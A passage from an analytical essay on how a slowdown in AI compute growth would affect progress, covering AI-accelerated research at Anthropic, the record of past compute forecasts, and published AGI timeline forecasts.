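In this model, if compute stopped growing, progress would continue at its current pace or faster, because research productivity rises with capability and the equation has no term for ideas getting harder to find. Developers would lose only the extra speed that more compute would have brought. The model assumes compute doubles every six months, so after a year without growth, a developer would have a quarter of the compute it had expected and make progress at half the expected speed.

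The two equations give similar results for the first year or two but very different ones after ten years. The equation in which new ideas get harder to find seems the better guide to a slowdown without AGI, because diminishing returns to research are well documented in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, and because *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a period after AI has automated machine learning engineering.

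### AI research by AI

If AI systems can do some of the research, better models could lead to better methods without more chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong this effect has to be before progress accelerates with no growth at all in outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and derive the condition

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

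The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Both have grown about threefold a year, so the return is roughly 1. Capability is measured on Epoch AI's index, where a 2.7-fold gain in effective compute is worth about 6.5 points and a tenfold gain is worth 15. Each additional point therefore has to make research more than about 15% (1/6.5) more productive.

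Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point increase in a model's capability score currently raises engineers' productivity by 9% at most. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain, but they also think the benefit per point is rising.

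The threshold is uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate collected, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to 7%, which the 9% would already exceed. If they improve 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to 18%.

Below the threshold, AI research speeds up progress but gives little protection against a compute slowdown. On the central figures, each improvement in capability leads to a further one about 0.6 times as large (0.09 × 6.5), which leads to another, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the original improvement. But this multiplier applies to the growth in chips and staff, so if that growth halves, the total eventually halves too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise distinguishes rapid progress from self-amplifying progress, and notes that a developer could reach self-amplifying progress before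 any acceleration became visible.

The loop could also weaken after a strong start. If AI agents improve only some parts of training, the other parts soon account for most of the cost. In one experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their results leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human experts kept finding improvements.

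### What Anthropic's data show

Anthropic has shown outsiders more of its evidence than other developers have. In a public risk report in August 2026, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version stated this with less certainty and gave a central estimate of just under twofold. Later system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, gave speed-ups of at least 1.5-fold and then 1.7-fold, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

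METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

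Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that details of what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

The evidence METR could publish is consistent with a smaller effect. The acceleration was only 1.4-fold when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. New hires, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of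 RSI?* reports that they can't explain why it lasted. Anthropic employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR gave these answers very little weight.

If METR's central estimates are right, Anthropic's progress sped up during this period even though its compute growth did not, but its spending on compute was still quadrupling each year. The effect of a compute slowdown would depend on whether AI's contribution to progress survived it. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic improves its models twice as fast as it did before October 2025, that AI provides 80% of the increase, and that a slowdown cuts compute-dependent progress to a quarter of its rate. If AI's contribution stayed intact, Anthropic would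 still improve its models at 1.1 times the earlier pace. If AI's contribution shrank along with everything else, it would improve them at only half that pace.

### Can AI labor replace experiments?

AI researchers may produce ideas faster than their employer has the compute to test them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could speed up its own development on a fixed stock of chips. How strong the objection is depends on how well labor can substitute for compute. If research output is compute^(2/3) × labor^(1/3), a thousandfold increase in labor on the same chips yields ten times as much research. If output is instead the harmonic mean of the two, which makes them much poorer substitutes, and they start out equal, then adding labor alone can't more than double output.

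Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labor can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute's share is two-thirds, the bottleneck cuts the return to AI labor to about a third, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

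Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that limited experiments and months-long training runs would slow progress but argues that both have plausible workarounds. METR's assessment offers some support, as it found no evidence of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months. But METR had little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work. A shortage of experiments would also be hard to spot at a company whose compute was growing quickly.

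Compute also limits AI labor, which runs on chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. As long as that share is small, the agents take little compute away from experiments. If the stock of chips hardly grew, each additional agent would leave less compute for testing the ideas agents produce, unless developers kept reducing the compute needed to run models.

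A developer could learn a lot about how labor and compute affect research progress by randomly assigning different amounts of each to its research teams and comparing how much progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues concede that this would be expensive, so they suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

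## Published forecasts and their record so far

Whitfill and colleagues argue that AI capabilities grow in proportion to compute. If they are right, a forecast of AI progress can be no better than the compute forecast behind it. People have published compute forecasts since at least 2018, so some are old enough to check.

### Early predictions of a stall

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years. It had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI expected the trend to last several more years, because companies could afford far more chips for training if the results were valuable enough.

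Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long anyone could afford the growth in computing that OpenAI had found in the largest AI experiments. AlphaGo Zero, then the largest, had cost roughly $10 million, and on OpenAI's trend the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that a company would spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about what Amazon or Google then spent on all research and development in a year. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output, the share it once spent on the Manhattan Project. On these assumptions, companies would become unable to afford the trend in 2022 or early 2023, and the government by mid-2024. Even if special chips made computing a thousand times cheaper, the trend would last only three or four years longer. Carey called these dates upper bounds, since growth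 could stop earlier if AI proved less useful than expected.

Growth at that pace did stop earlier, even though companies could have afforded to continue it. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the largest training run less than doubled in size between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5–12 million. Staying on the trend would have required a run about a hundred times as large, costing $0.2–1.5 billion, which companies apparently didn't think worthwhile.

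OpenAI's trend was also based on only 15 systems. Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues (2022) measured it again with a much larger dataset. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months, or grew 4.3-fold a year, while compute for the largest corporate models doubled every ten months. The industry's growth since then has been close to the 4.3-fold rate.

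Carey correctly assumed that hardware price-performance would improve 1.2- to 1.8-fold a year; the actual rate has been about 1.4 to 1.5. But the forecast overestimated how fast spending would grow. Spending that starts at $10 million in mid-2018 and grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues later measured, reaches $20 billion only in early 2027.

In *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser extended the same 3.4-month trend. They calculated that a single model would cost more than US GDP in June 2026 if the price of computing stayed the same, or in May 2027 if compute per dollar doubled every two years. Chips would run out sooner, since by December 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data center for three years. A tenfold error in the number of chips would move that date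 by only a year.

CSET's 2022 paper "AI and Compute" correctly suggested that the trend had already begun to slow. But it also predicted that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year. Extrapolating 11.5-fold annual growth until it becomes absurd shows that it must end, but not what rate will replace it.

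CSET's engineering estimates were much better than its judgment of what companies would pay. It estimated that a GPT-4 a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would take at least 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. OpenAI trained the real GPT-4 that same year with about half as much. CSET also described a model that would keep 83,000 GPUs busy for a year and cost over $2 billion, which it considered well within the means of a nation-state. At the chip speed it assumed, that run comes to 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than xAI, a private company, used for Grok 4 about three years later. CSET's main hardware error was to overestimate the difficulty of making many chips work together. It called this arguably the main obstacle to further scaling when a large run used 4,480 GPUs, but by 2024 developers were training on about 100,000.

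A 2024 forum post gave a 33% chance that, because of limits on electricity, the number of GPUs in frontier training runs would grow much more slowly directly after GPT-5. The largest data center at the time drew about 150 megawatts. GPT-5 might need 250 megawatts, and the next tenfold increase in GPUs would need 2.5 gigawatts. Building that capacity could take four years, which would slow growth in the number of GPUs to about 1.8-fold a year.

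The estimated construction time was about right, since Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, four years after the post. The estimated growth rate was also close. Abilene has roughly 408,000 chips, about four times as many as the largest systems had in 2024, so the number about doubled each year. But the newer chips are much faster, so the speed of the largest systems still grew 3.2-fold a year. The author also conceded in an update that developers could probably get around the limit by training at several sites. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, more because of competition and a chip shortage than because of electricity.

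### Forecasts that growth would continue

Wall Street analysts expected capital spending to keep growing, but by far too little. Mint's breakdown of the 183% average rise in their estimates for 2027 shows that the error was general:

| Company | Rise in the consensus estimate of fiscal 2027 capex |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 266% |
| Oracle | 262% |
| Meta | 162% |
| Amazon | 147% |
| Microsoft | 78% |

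For each company, this was the largest upward revision in at least a decade. Analysts at first expected Alphabet to spend $82 billion in 2027. By the summer of 2026, the company planned to spend up to $205 billion that year.

Some of the rise reflects higher prices for chips and memory, and companies could still cut their 2027 plans. But the average revision over the past decade was also upward, by 33%, so analysts seem to underestimate capex even in calmer times. Another 33% revision would raise Morgan Stanley's 2028 forecast from $1.76 trillion to $2.3 trillion. Growth over the bank's 2027 figure would then be 43% instead of 7%.

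Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, starts from the rule that a trend will continue unless there is a clear reason for it to stop. It expects the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, on systems that cost about $200 billion. If Grok 4 is the reference, that means 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than twice the run that Epoch had judged feasible a year earlier. Several of the trends behind this forecast have so far run ahead of it:

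| Quantity | Yearly growth expected to 2030 | Growth since |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training run | 4- to 5-fold | no larger run known since Grok 4 |
| Revenue of AI developers | 3-fold | over 4-fold in 2025, then 3.5-fold in eight months (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Installed AI computing capacity | 2.3-fold | 3-fold in 2025 |
| Power for frontier AI | 2.1-fold | 2.3-fold (largest single site) |

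The row that matters most is the one nobody outside the companies can fill in.

Epoch also said AI development could depart from these trends if investors lost confidence, governments regulated tightly, chips or energy ran short, or AI automated much of its own research. There were signs of each by late 2026, including the Texas pause, Nvidia's supply shortage and the faster progress at Anthropic. But Epoch attached no probabilities to these risks, so nobody can say whether it rated them correctly. The forecast is also conditional on investment continuing to grow. Epoch argues that AI able to automate a significant part of the economy would justify the expense, but it does not predict that investors will pay.

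Edelman and Ho argued that compute scaling would slow early in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published the same year as *AI in 2030*. They disagreed with *AI in 2030* mostly about how investors behave, not about what factories and power companies can deliver. Spending since then has been closer to the forecast in *AI in 2030*, but the two forecasts differ most in the years just before 2030.

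A third forecast from 2025 was too low on compute and too high on capabilities. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. Its *Compute Forecast* assumed that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold, so that company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. In 2025, the world's compute tripled and OpenAI's quadrupled. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

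### How a compute slowdown shapes AGI timelines

The oldest way to forecast AGI from compute is to estimate how much compute AGI needs and see when the trend reaches that amount. Carey compared the largest experiments with the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. The median estimate was 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 came close to that in 2025 without being AGI. Carey had pointed out that the estimates ranged from a tiny fraction of this figure to ten million times as much, and that the comparison assumed an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. Ajeya Cotra's later report, which also allowed for better algorithms, gave a median date of 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Two later models kept her method and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research.

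Since nobody knows where the threshold is, a forecaster can instead give each further factor of ten in compute some chance of being enough:

chance of AGI in a year ≈ chance per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude added that year

Fourfold annual growth in compute adds 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and 1.4-fold growth adds 0.15, so slowing from the first rate to the second cuts the yearly chance of AGI to about a quarter of its earlier level. The chance is therefore highest around the time compute grows fastest. It probably stays high somewhat longer than the fast growth lasts, since progress may trail compute by two or three years, as one reply to *Slowdown After 2028* suggested.

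One forecaster wrote in 2026 that the chance of AGI was about 10% a year from 2027 to 2032, notably lower until 2038 and lower still after that, with a median arrival date of 2032 or 2033. The forecaster gave three reasons for the decline: growth slows, several years of failure at one level of compute make it less likely that this level is enough, and a lasting political ban becomes more likely over time.

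The median of such a forecast can be very unstable. In an example with illustrative probabilities, compute grows fourfold a year from 2027 through 2031 and 1.4-fold a year afterwards. At the end of 2031, the yearly chance of AGI, if it has not yet arrived, falls to a quarter of its previous level.

| Yearly chance, 2027–2031 | Yearly chance from 2032 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2031 | Median date |
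|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 3.25% | 50% | end of 2031 |
| 12% | 3% | 47% | late 2033 |
| 11% | 2.75% | 44% | end of 2035 |
| 10% | 2.5% | 41% | mid-2038 |

Two people who put the yearly chance of AGI at 13% and 10% nearly agree about the next five years, but their medians are more than six years apart. The forecast in the top row would change even more if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2031. The same person would then have to move the median to about the end of 2052, without having changed any beliefs.

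If AGI needs twice the compute available when spending levels off, developers would wait about two years for it if compute grows 1.4-fold a year, compared with six months if it grows fourfold. This assumes that progress depends on outside compute. If AI systems do much of the research themselves, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year could keep rising after compute growth slows.

### What current forecasters assume about compute

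Published dates for AGI differ by decades, partly because they refer to different things:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | August 2026 | automated coder | November 2027 | developers go as fast as is technically feasible |
| Halstead (AI Futures Project) | August 2026 | automated coder | January 2029 | same |
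| Lifland (AI Futures Project) | August 2026 | automated coder | January 2030 | same |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | July 2026 | first general AI system | October 2032 | none |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The first three dates come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). An automated coder, which is a much lower bar than AGI, is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

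AI Futures Project's simplest method leaves out compute. Kokotajlo estimates that AI multiplies the productivity of programmers at AI companies by 2, and that the multiplier's excess over 1 doubles every five months. An automated coder corresponds to a multiplier of 20, so the excess has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. The full model includes compute, and the group expects growth in both compute and the number of human researchers to slow. It gives this slowdown as one reason its distributions have such long tails. Lifland gives a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030, but reaches 90% only in October 2070.

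The group's newest forecast is much more aggressive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If they are right, the limits on compute hardly matter, because chipmakers have already planned most of the 2027 supply.

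They changed their minds mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to show that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Several simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Most of these methods use recent data from Anthropic, so they are not independent, and METR's estimate of the speedup had a wide range.

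Other informed people read the same evidence more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some forecasters are overreacting. A reader of one of the group's earlier forecasts suspected that progress had sped up only temporarily, because developers were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low base. Ord expects slower progress from 2027 for a similar reason.

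The group's dates have also changed a lot. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August he had moved it to November 2027. It is reasonable to revise a forecast when evidence arrives, but a median that moves two years in less than a year is a poor basis for planning a power plant.

At the other extreme, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 for its experts and 2047 for its superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. It counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median chance that most of its members will agree AGI exists before 2100 is 80%, and the 2050 date leaves out the cases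 in which AGI arrives after 2100 or never. The Metaculus AGI question has no such condition. Metaculus also has a question on an easier milestone, "weakly general AI", with a median of August 2028.

Neither the panel nor Metaculus ties its date to a path for compute. Someone who answers 2050 might expect investors to lose patience in 2029, or might expect compute to keep growing while AI fails to master some kinds of work. The answers show how widely informed people disagree, but they are little help in predicting whether money, power or chips will run short first. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people to forecast hyperscaler capex, chip production and the power draw of the largest training system in 2028 and 2030, and then to give their AGI date under a high and a low path for compute. They could check the first set of forecasts within a few years, long before most of the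 AGI dates arrive.
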